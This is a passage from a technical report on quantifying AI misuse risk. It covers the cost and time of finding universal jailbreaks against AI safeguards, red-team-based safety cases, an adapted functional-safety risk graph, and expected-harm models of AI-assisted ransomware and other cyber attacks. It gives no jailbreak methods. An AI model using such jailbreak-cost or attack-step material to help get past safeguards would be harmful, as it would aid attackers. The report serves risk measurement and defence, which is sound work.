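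The cost also depends on how well the attacker searches. For chemistry requests to Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues estimate $102 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before testing them fully, and $719 for one who tests every candidate in full.

They also correct for near-duplicates, since ten variations on one technique reveal less weakness than ten different techniques. If w is the weight of each candidate and R is a table of how much each pair overlaps, the effective number of successes is

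(Σw)² / (wᵀRw).

Ten equally weighted successes count as ten if they have nothing in common and as one if they are identical. If every pair has an overlap of 0.5, they count as 1.8. Functional safety engineers make a similar allowance when two valves can fail from the same cause.

The AI Security Institute measures how long experts take to get past AI systems' safeguards. For two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method against one, and more than seven hours to develop a new method against the other. The institute describes this as significant progress in safeguards against biological misuse, but one search gives only a very rough estimate of the average search time. If search times follow an exponential distribution, which assumes a constant chance of success per hour, a single seven-hour search is consistent with an average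 anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours (95% interval).

Mistakes in judging the responses make small failure rates especially hard to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)),

where α is the true rate. The automated judges that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. With those error rates, a safeguard with a true PFD of 0.001 would appear to have one of about 0.024, and nearly all of its recorded failures would be false alarms. This matters little for counting universal jailbreaks, because a few false alarms can't raise a method's success rate to 75%. But it means that nobody could verify a PFD of 0.001 in this way without having people check every recorded failure.

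### Measuring the effort a safeguard adds

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from how much longer a safeguard makes an attacker take. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that the help its model gives novices adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

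The developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and plots each member's time against the number of requests answered. Closing testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust that estimate for methods that would be illegal to test.

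The model then converts time into risk. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes Q useful requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q),

where p is the chance of success after a given time. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. The yearly expected harm is

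a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The model's contribution is this figure minus the same figure for a world without the model. A safeguard reduces harm here because some people give up before they succeed.

Righetti estimates that, among people who put in at least a month, the share who continue halves each time the duration doubles. Suppose each person makes one request a day and succeeds only on the 90th.

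| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Total time | Share who last that long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 32% |
| 7 hours, once | 3 months | 32% |
| 1 month, once | 4 months | 24% |
| 1 day for every request | 6 months | 16% |

Spending seven hours to find a universal jailbreak barely lengthens a three-month project. A safeguard that adds a day of work to every request halves the number of people who finish, a risk reduction factor of 2. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a factor of at least 10. To reach that, the safeguard would have to stretch the project to 30 months.

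These results depend on Righetti's rough persistence figures. They leave out people whom a safeguard deters from starting, people who get caught because the attack takes longer, and attackers who switch to another model. But they show that the risk reduction from a safeguard depends on how persistent attackers are as well as on the safeguard, so laboratory tests of the safeguard alone can't determine it.

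Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that attempts are independent, which a shared jailbreak would violate. They therefore simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection. In their example, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices still need time to do the rest of the work. A developer who can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act before then.

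The one-month response time is arbitrary, and the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. The argument also fails for harms that take only a few days or requests, because an attacker could do the damage before the developer reacts. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### Evidence published since then

The AI Security Institute, which worked on the safety case, wrote in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that it wants developers to be able to set limits on measured safeguard effectiveness and base release decisions on them. AI companies' published evidence has fallen short of that. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI Lab Watch judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse were robust, but not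 a full, valid safety case. It found almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report.

The newer tests provide only some of the inputs for Clymer and colleagues' model. The institute reports how long an expert takes to find one universal jailbreak and says only that a novice would take far longer. The model requires the novice's time over months of requests, with account closures included. FAR.AI's dollar figures don't provide that time either. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, so a novice might still be able to afford a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find.

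## Rebuilding the IEC 61508 risk graph with actor counts and uplift

To work out how strong a safeguard must be, a developer has to combine the number of attempts, the help the model gives and the obstacles that remain. The risk graph does a similar job for valves and furnaces. There appears to be no published version for AI misuse, so the mapping below was constructed to test the idea, using invented inputs.

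### New meanings for the four parameters

| Parameter | On a process plant | For AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| C | Deaths to expect if people are in the area | Severity of a successful attack |
| F | Share of time that people spend in the danger zone | Share of attempts whose actors can use the model under its release condition |
| P | Chance that people can't escape | Chance that neither bottlenecks nor outside defences stop an attempt made with the model's help |
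| W | Yearly rate of the unwanted event without the protection | Actor count × attempt rate |

The consequence parameter, C, changes least. It still determines the tolerable frequency, but it doesn't have to be measured in deaths. The process-industry standard (IEC, 2016) includes guidance on risk graphs for environmental damage and asset loss, so a cybercrime version could measure C in money.

F is 1 if anyone can open an account. If the developer vets its users and only a tenth of attempts come from people who pass, F is 0.1. Anterola and colleagues, whose model is the closest published one to this mapping, use an "exposure scalar" for the same purpose. They set it to 1 for public access and below 1 for vetted access, but let it exceed 1 for open weights, because people can retrain a downloaded model or remove its safeguards. F can't exceed 1 because it is a share of attempts, so the rebuilt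 graph has to represent that extra danger as greater uplift or as a safeguard that no longer works.

P combines two numbers, the chance p that an attempt succeeds without the model and the uplift U. W is the actor count N times the attempt rate a. With T for the tolerable frequency, the formula behind the standard graph becomes

required PFD = T / (N × a × F × p × U).

The risk reduction factor is the inverse of this PFD. U covers only the chance of success, so if the model also leads more people to try, N or a has to rise to account for them.

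### Three sets of inputs

Suppose that 200 people are motivated to attempt an attack, that each tries once in 20 years, and that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds without AI. A publicly available model with an uplift of 20 raises the chance of success to one in 500. Together they make ten attempts a year and succeed 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. If the tolerable frequency is 0.0001 a year, the safeguard must reduce successful attacks by a factor of 200, which corresponds to SIL 2.

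Other analysts might choose different values for the actor count and the uplift and agree on everything else:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor count | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Uplift | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Successes per year without a safeguard | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
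| Required risk reduction | 5 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Integrity level | below SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

Calibrated like the standard graph, from the top of each range, the formula gives these cells for public access and the same tolerable frequency:

| Chance of success with the model | Up to 1 attempt a year | Up to 10 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | none | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| Up to 0.01 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
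| Up to 0.1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

An F of 0.1 lowers each requirement by one level.

Strictly, a safeguard that faces ten attempts a year should be rated by its dangerous failures per hour rather than by the PFD table. *Designing Control and Protection Systems with Regard to Integrated Functional Safety* (Śliwiński and Piesik, 2021) lists the bands for this rate, and SIL 1 covers 1 to 10 failures per million hours. In the middle case, each attempt has a 0.002 chance of success once the safeguard has failed, so the tolerable failure rate is 0.0001 / 0.002 = 0.05 a year, or about 5.7 per million hours. That falls in SIL 1 instead of SIL 2, and the result would be the same with 2,000 actors as with 200.

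Ignoring the number of demands makes sense for a valve that stays broken until the next demand reveals the fault, but not for a safeguard that misses one attempt in 200 and works on the others. The risk reduction factor is therefore more useful here than the SIL, which only gives a sense of scale.

### Harm that no safeguard can remove

The formula contains a mistake that is easy to miss. When the shutdown system on a tank works, the tank doesn't burst. When a model refuses to help, the attacker is back where they would have been without it, and still has a small chance of success. With public access, the rate of successful attacks is really

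N × a × p × (1 + (U − 1) × PFD).

In the middle case, N × a × p is 0.001 a year without any uplift from the model. That is already ten times the tolerable frequency, so even a perfect safeguard would miss the target.

The tolerable frequency therefore has to limit the harm that the model adds. The required risk reduction becomes N × a × p × (U − 1) / T, which gives 4, 190 and 5,900 for the three cases instead of 5, 200 and 6,000. The required SIL doesn't change in any of them because the uplift is large. With an uplift of 1.5 in the middle case, the original formula gives a factor of 15, which is SIL 1, while the corrected formula gives 5, which is below the SIL 1 range.

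This correction also changes what the tolerable frequency means. At a plant, it limits the danger that people face from a hazard, whereas for a model it limits how much one developer adds to a danger that already exists. If ten developers each add the permitted amount, the total added danger is ten times that amount. A regulator would therefore have to divide a total limit among developers, much as a plant operator divides one among hazards.

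### What a target between 5 and 6,000 is worth

The low and high cases differ by a factor of 1,200 only because they use different guesses for the number of actors and how much the model helps them. Both cases assume the same safeguard and the same attack.

Suppose a developer builds for the middle case and achieves the factor of 200. If the low inputs are right, attacks succeed at one-fortieth of the tolerable rate, and some of the money and inconvenience was unnecessary. If the high inputs are right, attacks succeed 0.003 times a year, or about once in 330 years, which is 30 times the tolerable rate. Successful attacks would be so rare in either case that the developer would probably never find out which inputs were right.

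The two guesses are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the full range slightly overstates the uncertainty. An analyst could treat each range as a 90% interval, assume that the two inputs are independent, and give each a lognormal distribution, in which an error is as likely to multiply the estimate by a given factor as to divide it by that factor. The required level would then have a 4% chance of being below SIL 1, a 33% chance of being SIL 1, 50% for SIL 2, 13% for SIL 3, and 0.5% for SIL 4 or beyond.

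A roughly 50% chance that the requirement is SIL 2 is still poor guidance for whoever has to build the safeguard. The median is also the wrong target for a developer who cares about expected harm, because a few combinations of large inputs account for most of that harm. The median required risk reduction is a factor of about 170, but reducing the average rate of added and existing attacks in the original formula to the tolerable frequency takes a factor of about 610.

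### Earlier graphs with a security parameter

Engineers have already extended the risk graph to cover attackers who tamper with a plant's protective equipment. Much of this work comes from Gdańsk University of Technology in Poland. In *Security aspects in functional safety analysis*, Barnert, Kosmowski and colleagues (2014) add a parameter for the security of the plant's control system. They reason that weak security makes a dangerous event more frequent without changing its consequences, so the graph requires a higher SIL when security is weaker.

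One way Barnert and colleagues rate security is by evaluation assurance level, a Common Criteria scale from EAL1 to EAL7. They count levels 1 and 2 as low security, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 to 7 as high. They also offer a simpler version in which levels 3 and 4 are already satisfactory, because products rarely reach the top three. But an assurance level measures how thoroughly evaluators have checked a product, and Barnert and colleagues warn that a higher one doesn't necessarily mean better security.

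For AI misuse, the bigger gap is that the parameter, like an attack-potential score, leaves out how many people want to attack.

A later method from the same group applies security at the end of the process instead. *Integrated Functional Safety and Cybersecurity. Analysis Method for Smart Manufacturing Systems* (Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik, 2019) sets the required level with an ordinary risk graph, then uses security to limit the level that engineers may claim for the finished equipment.

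Their example is a door lock on a machine that treats yarn for tyres. The graph requires performance level d, on a machinery safety scale from a to e. According to the manufacturers' failure data, the lock and its controls fail dangerously 0.032 times per million hours, which is good enough for level e. The researchers then rate seven aspects of security from 1 to 4, and the ratings (3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2) average 2.43. For equipment that can tolerate one fault, an average below 2.5 limits the claim to level d, so the lock just meets its requirement.

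One more point for any of the seven aspects would have raised the average to 2.57 and allowed a claim of level e. That point could have come from data confidentiality, which Kosmowski and colleagues say often plays a minor role in safety systems. They let analysts weight the aspects by importance, but experts also assign those weights, on a scale from 1 to 10.

Śliwiński and Piesik come closer to an attack rate. They calculate the risk from failures as frequency × PFD × consequence and the risk from attacks as frequency × vulnerability × consequence, then add the two. Vulnerability is the chance that an attack leads to the harm, so it plays the same role as P in the rebuilt graph. However, their matrix for attacks gives frequency only as low, medium, high or very high, so an engineer has no rate to put in the formula.

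All of these methods connect security levels to SILs. Malm and colleagues cite IEC guidance that there is no direct correlation between the two. They explain that the failure rates behind a SIL describe random faults, while an attacker's resources, knowledge and motivation are not random. One could still define a conversion, but not justify it with failure statistics.

### The draft standard that divided by four

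IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Its security levels run from 1 to 4 and describe the attacker a system should withstand, from someone who breaks a rule by accident to a highly motivated group with extensive resources.

The draft that multiplied likelihood by impact and divided by 4 was an early version of part 3-2. With R for the product of the two scores, it set the security level at

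the whole-number part of (R/4 − 1/4), up to a maximum of 4.

*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) points out that this behaves oddly at the boundaries. A score of 8 gives level 1, because 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, and a score of 9 gives level 2, because 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.

His main objection is that the scores are ordinal. An impact of 3 ranks above an impact of 2, but it could be slightly worse or five times worse. If the draft had used the letters A to E instead, it would have been obvious that B × C / 4 has no meaning.

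To see what goes wrong, suppose that each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase:

| Impact | Likelihood | Score | Security level | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (5) | Remote (1) | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| Major (4) | Unlikely (2) | 8 | 1 | 100 |
| Moderate (3) | Possible (3) | 9 | 2 | 100 |
| Major (4) | Remote (1) | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Minor (2) | Unlikely (2) | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The first three threats carry the same risk but get three different scores and two different levels. The last two get the same score, although one carries ten times the risk of the other. With tenfold steps, adding the scores would have ranked all five correctly, though other steps would need different arithmetic. Braband asks why the draft multiplied them. He reports that in a similar scoring method for equipment failures, two cases with the same score can differ in risk by a factor of almost 1,000.

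Braband also found no justification for treating 4 as the tolerable risk and no explanation of how one number could replace the seven separate levels the rest of the series uses. After the draft failed its vote, the work had to start again.

The rebuilt graph avoids the arithmetical error. Actors, attempts per year and probabilities can be multiplied because a value of 20 is twice a value of 10. An analyst who derived P from an attack-potential score would reintroduce the error, since nobody knows what chance of success corresponds to a score of 14. Using these quantities also doesn't resolve Braband's broader complaint, in his later paper on railways, that it seems a fallacy to quantify risk reduction for IT security the way safety engineers do.

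### Inputs that depend on each other

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the inputs vary independently, and vetting can make the result badly wrong. Suppose 20 of the 200 actors are specialists, each with a 0.001 chance of success without AI, and the other 180 have practically none. The average is still 0.0001. If the developer then restricts the model to people with professional credentials, and only the 20 specialists pass, F falls to 0.1. The graph then requires a factor of 20 instead of 200, and SIL 1 instead of SIL 2.

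But the specialists still make one attempt a year between them, with a 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 chance of success, so the expected rate is 0.02 successes a year. Vetting has excluded 90% of the actors without reducing the risk, so the true requirement is still a risk reduction factor of 200.

Actor count and uplift are also likely to rise together, because a more helpful model brings the attack within reach of more people. If the two inputs moved exactly in step across their ranges, the average rate of attacks would require a risk reduction factor of about 1,770 instead of 610. This would raise the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3, even though the range of each input is unchanged. The number of attempts can also depend on the safeguard, if attackers see how strong it is before deciding what to do.

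Some attempts may bypass the safeguard entirely. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) studies this problem for a chemical reactor. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the failure probabilities of successive protections, which assumes that the protections fail independently. A reactor's control system and safety system normally have separate hardware, but they often exchange data, so an attacker who takes over one can use the connection to reach the other.

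Tantawy and colleagues derive the probability of failure on demand (PFD) that the safety system needs to meet. As the chance of a successful attack on the safety system approaches a limit, the required risk reduction goes to infinity. Past that limit, no improvement in hardware reliability is enough.

The same thing happens with a leaked model. Let b be the share of attempts that use a copy without safeguards, and R the risk reduction needed overall. The safeguard on the official version needs

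PFD = (1/R − b) / (1 − b).

With R at 200, the safeguard must achieve a factor of 200 if there is no leaked copy, 250 if one attempt in 1,000 uses one, and about 1,000 if four in 1,000 do. At five in 1,000, attempts using the leaked copy take up the whole allowance, and the safeguard on the official version would have to stop every attempt. A developer could then spend heavily on refusals and filters when it needed better protection against theft.

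### Calibration without a record

Someone has to choose the tolerable frequency, and AI companies have seldom stated theirs in a form that fits the formula. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of what the companies have published, quotes one provider that focuses on requests posing a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The reviewers credited the specific amounts but gave the provider only 17% for defining its risk tolerance.

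The quoted wording gives no yearly frequency. If "non-trivial" means more than once in 100 years, the middle case needs a risk reduction factor of only 2. If it means more than once in a million years, the factor is 20,000, which corresponds to SIL 4.

Even when the harm limit is a number, halving it can change the required SIL. Using their own illustrative inputs, Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the added harm from a highly capable cyber model below $1 billion a year would require reducing exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. That is a risk reduction factor of about 67, which falls in SIL 1. A limit of $500 million would require reducing exposure to about 0.74%, a factor of about 135, which falls in SIL 2.

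The other inputs have no record to check them against. Tantawy and colleagues put the chance of a direct attack on their reactor's control system at about 0.033, based on their own penetration tests and a public database of software flaws. They acknowledge that researchers dispute such figures and that there is no agreed data comparable to the data on equipment failures. They could at least test the actual controller, whereas nobody can run a test to count the people who want to carry out an attack.

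Waiting for events doesn't help much either. At 95% confidence, fifty years without a successful attack would rule out only rates above about 0.06 a year. That history would be compatible with the middle case's rate of 0.02 a year without a safeguard, and with a rate a thousand times lower. Confirming that a safeguard had achieved the tolerable frequency of 0.0001 a year would take about 30,000 years without a successful attack.

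### Harms with no upper limit

The standard graph has a top category for severity, and in the version that the engineering company ABB reproduces, the worst combination requires more than one safety function. Śliwiński and Piesik use a finer scale whose highest category is 10 to 100 deaths. Such limits can work for a plant because an explosion can reach only so many people, but an epidemic has no comparable limit.

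Adding categories is easy, but the numbers soon fall outside the SIL scale. If 99% of successful attacks would kill ten people and 1% would kill a million, the average is about 10,000 deaths, and the rare outcome accounts for 99.9% of that average. An analyst who chose C based on the typical successful attack would miss nearly all of the expected harm.

It is better to treat the two outcomes as separate hazards. If the tolerable frequency is 0.0001 a year for ten deaths and is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, it is one in a billion a year for a million deaths. In the middle case, the smaller outcome occurs 0.0198 times a year without a safeguard and requires a risk reduction factor of 198, or SIL 2. The larger one occurs 0.0002 times a year and requires a factor of 200,000, twice the upper limit of SIL 4.

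The rare outcome therefore sets the required risk reduction, which is proportional to the 1% share the analyst assumed for that outcome. If the true share were 0.01%, the required risk reduction factor would be 2,000 and the level would be SIL 3. The true share could not be determined from past attacks.

### Finding the input that matters

The SIL from the rebuilt graph is too unstable to serve as a target. The graph's inputs are more useful because they show where analysts disagree. If one analyst favours SIL 1 and another favours SIL 3, they may find that they agree about the model and differ only about how many people would misuse it.

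They can also work backwards and ask how far each input could move before the level changed. For the middle case, with the other inputs fixed:

| Input | Value used | SIL 2 holds between |
|---|---|---|
| Actor count | 200 | 100 and 1,000 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.05 | 0.025 and 0.25 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.0001 | 0.00005 and 0.0005 |
| Uplift | 20 | 10 and 100 |
| Tolerable frequency | 0.0001 | 0.00002 and 0.0002 |

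It is easier to determine whether there are more than 1,000 such people than to estimate their exact number, and the answer may be clear enough to act on. The table also shows where research would help most. Righetti's two overall rates of intent to start an epidemic differ by a factor of 30, so the level depends on which one is right. The 95% interval for uplift in the laboratory trial with 153 novices spans a factor of about 3.5. For that kind of attack, better evidence about intent would probably narrow the result more than another trial would.

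Torres-Echeverria notes that risk graphs can be useful as a first screening before LOPA, although many companies use them on their own. The rebuilt graph could serve as a screen only for ruling attacks out. If an attack stays below SIL 1 even with the most pessimistic defensible inputs, a developer can reasonably turn to other threats. The example attack can't be ruled out this way because its high case is SIL 3.

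Comparisons of risk are more reliable than estimates of its absolute level. If a developer is choosing between two safeguards for the same model and the same attackers, the actor count, attempt rate, uplift and tolerable frequency are the same for both and cancel out. A safeguard that lets through half as many attempts as the other halves the added harm, whether there are 20 actors or 2,000.

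## Expected-harm models of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks

The single level from a risk graph says nothing about how uncertain the inputs were. Expected-harm models keep the inputs as numbers. Analysts give each input a range, combine the ranges and get a distribution of yearly harm in dollars or deaths. For each way of attacking, or pathway,

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success,

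and the total is the sum over all pathways.

SaferAI, a research organisation, published a detailed method of this kind in December 2025. In describing it, Murray and colleagues argue that AI companies set limits on what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. They would prefer limits on the risk itself, as in aviation, where US regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They also point out that a numerical estimate is easier to disprove than a word like "significantly". If analysts predict that AI will multiply damage by ten and yearly losses barely change, they know to revise the estimate.

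### SaferAI's six steps

1. Choose scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
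5. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values for all the factors many times and collecting the results.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

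The fifth step has the least evidence behind it, because no data connect a benchmark score to a number of criminals. Some of the pairings are weak. For instance, the estimated size of a ransom depends on Cybench because Cybench includes cryptography, although Murray and colleagues concede that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark.

### One ransomware scenario in full

In the scenario they document most fully, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized businesses through flaws in software exposed to the internet. They copy the victim's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. These are the estimates without AI:

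| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
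| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60% to 90% |
| Average ransom, counting victims who don't pay | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The probabilities of the nine steps multiply to a 6.4% chance of success. Expected yearly damage is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

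The figure of ten groups comes from multiplying several guesses together. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, the crews that carry out attacks using a larger gang's ransomware. They keep the roughly one-third they assume are ten-person groups, then the 40% of those that target businesses of this size, the 40% that both copy and encrypt data, and the 29% that get in through software flaws. Other plausible shares give them 1 group or 40.

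Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. The model uses 200, a figure weighted toward the lowest estimate, which is how many attempts a team of ten could handle. At a 6.4% chance of success per attempt, a group would succeed about 13 times a year. This fits poorly with the historical cases cited as evidence, which suggest three or four successes per person, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten.

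The estimates have one outside check. They imply that each group collects $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people estimated to work as affiliates earned at the same rate per person, the total would be about $600 million, close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the order of magnitude of the product but not the individual factors, because an overestimate of one could offset an underestimate of another.

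### From single values to a distribution

Multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the expected harm, because some of the ranges are lopsided. For quantities such as the number of groups, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lower limit, m the most likely value and b the upper limit. If the limits for the number of groups were 1 and 40, the mean would be 13.5 instead of 10. For probabilities, they use distributions that stay between 0 and 1.

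Each round of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. The ransomware scenario used 100,000 rounds. Using a single expert in each round preserves any link between that person's answers. For example, an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing experts within a round would make such extreme combinations too rare.

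The next table shows the results with AI. The first five rows use the published most likely values, multiplied the same way as for the $102 million estimate, and the last two come from the simulation.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
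| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Product | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |
| Peak of simulated distribution | | $103 million | $196 million |
| Simulated 5th to 95th percentile | | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

AI multiplies the damage by about 2.5 when both estimates are calculated by multiplying the most likely values of the inputs. Most of that increase comes from the higher chance of success. The simulated peak of $103 million with AI isn't comparable to the $102 million without it, because the second figure is a product of most likely values, and the peak of a skewed distribution can lie far below that product.

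The simulated range for October 2025 spans a factor of about 200, which would cover more than two safety integrity levels. The simulation therefore leaves as much uncertainty as the risk graph did, but it quantifies that uncertainty.

The last column has also become less hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues report that by July 2026 the best models scored about 93% on Cybench but were still far from solving BountyBench.

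### What the nine experts disagreed about

Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which people answer separately, discuss their reasons and answer again. The study covered only the ransomware scenario. For each factor and each benchmark task, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. There were ten factors with five tasks each, which made 50 sets of answers.

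The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, only their estimates of quantities spread further apart. This is partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 1.

Some experts also seemed better than others at judging their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's average has reason to give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. One estimate was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value.

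Murray and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an estimator, because getting fifty answers from each expert for each of nine scenarios would have taken too long. They prompted it to answer as five different security specialists. For the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. It sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said that such a model could solve all the easier tasks too.

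### Results for the nine scenarios

The comparison across scenarios relies on these language-model estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased expected harm. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

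In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce harm. The language model's stated rationale was that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the result is partly an artefact of the ranges it gave. Suppose the range for the number of groups is 1 to 40 without AI, and the estimator gives 5 to 15 with AI, with 10 most likely in both cases. Under the formula above, the mean falls from 13.5 to 10, so expected harm drops by about a quarter even though the best guess hasn't changed.

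The estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI model and that defenders don't improve in response. They also can't cover a kind of attack that doesn't yet exist, because they multiply the current number of attempts, which is zero. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which steps of an attack to defend first, and for showing experts exactly where they disagree.

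### A dollar limit on added cyber harm

Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions include the chance that an attacker actually gets unrestricted use of the model. Anterola and colleagues have a similar factor in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, which tries to express different companies' safety thresholds in one unit. In effect, they calculate the harm that AI adds on each pathway as

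s × q × N × P × h.

N is the number of attempts per year without AI, and q is the number of extra attempts due to AI, as a share of N. P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and h is the harm if it does. The multiplier s is the exposure scalar, which is 1 for public access.

They start from the estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, and divide it among ten pathways. They then estimate what Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add if anyone could use it. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts and $10,000 per success, which gives $19.2 billion. Grouped by type of attacker, the results are:

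| Attackers | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI under public access |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill, high-volume | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business fraud and small-business ransomware | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Skilled intruders into large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Elite attackers of hardened organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| State-level | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
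| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Dividing a $1 billion limit by this total gives the maximum exposure mentioned earlier, about 1.5% of the level under public access.

### Multipliers for release conditions

Anterola and colleagues build the exposure multiplier from five parts:

s = (access × capability × throughput × detection failure) + leakage.

Access is how easily attackers can get the model, capability is how much of its ability they can still use, and throughput is how much work they can get it to do. Detection failure is how often monitoring misses attackers. Leakage covers routes such as theft of the model.

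| Release condition | Multiplier, from low-skill to state-level attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 for all | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 for all | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Vetting is least effective against state-level attackers because they can pose as legitimate customers. This barely affects total expected harm, since Anterola and colleagues assume the AI model adds almost nothing to the harm these attackers cause.

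Vetted access meets the $1 billion limit in this table only because its assumed multipliers are so low. It would fail if vetting reduced exposure about three times less than assumed. The figures are meant as targets for auditors to check, and measuring them would require data on, for example, how often identity checks accept the wrong person and how often accounts are hijacked.

### Which assumptions change the answer

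Two inputs rest mainly on outside evidence: the $500 billion total and a 60% success rate for skilled intruders, which comes from a test of Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues set nearly everything else by judgement, including the division into pathways, the number of extra attempts, the other success rates and the exposure multipliers. They also adjusted the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion. They say nobody should base a release decision on the figures without independent validation.

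Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Added harm under public access | Exposure that would keep it to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
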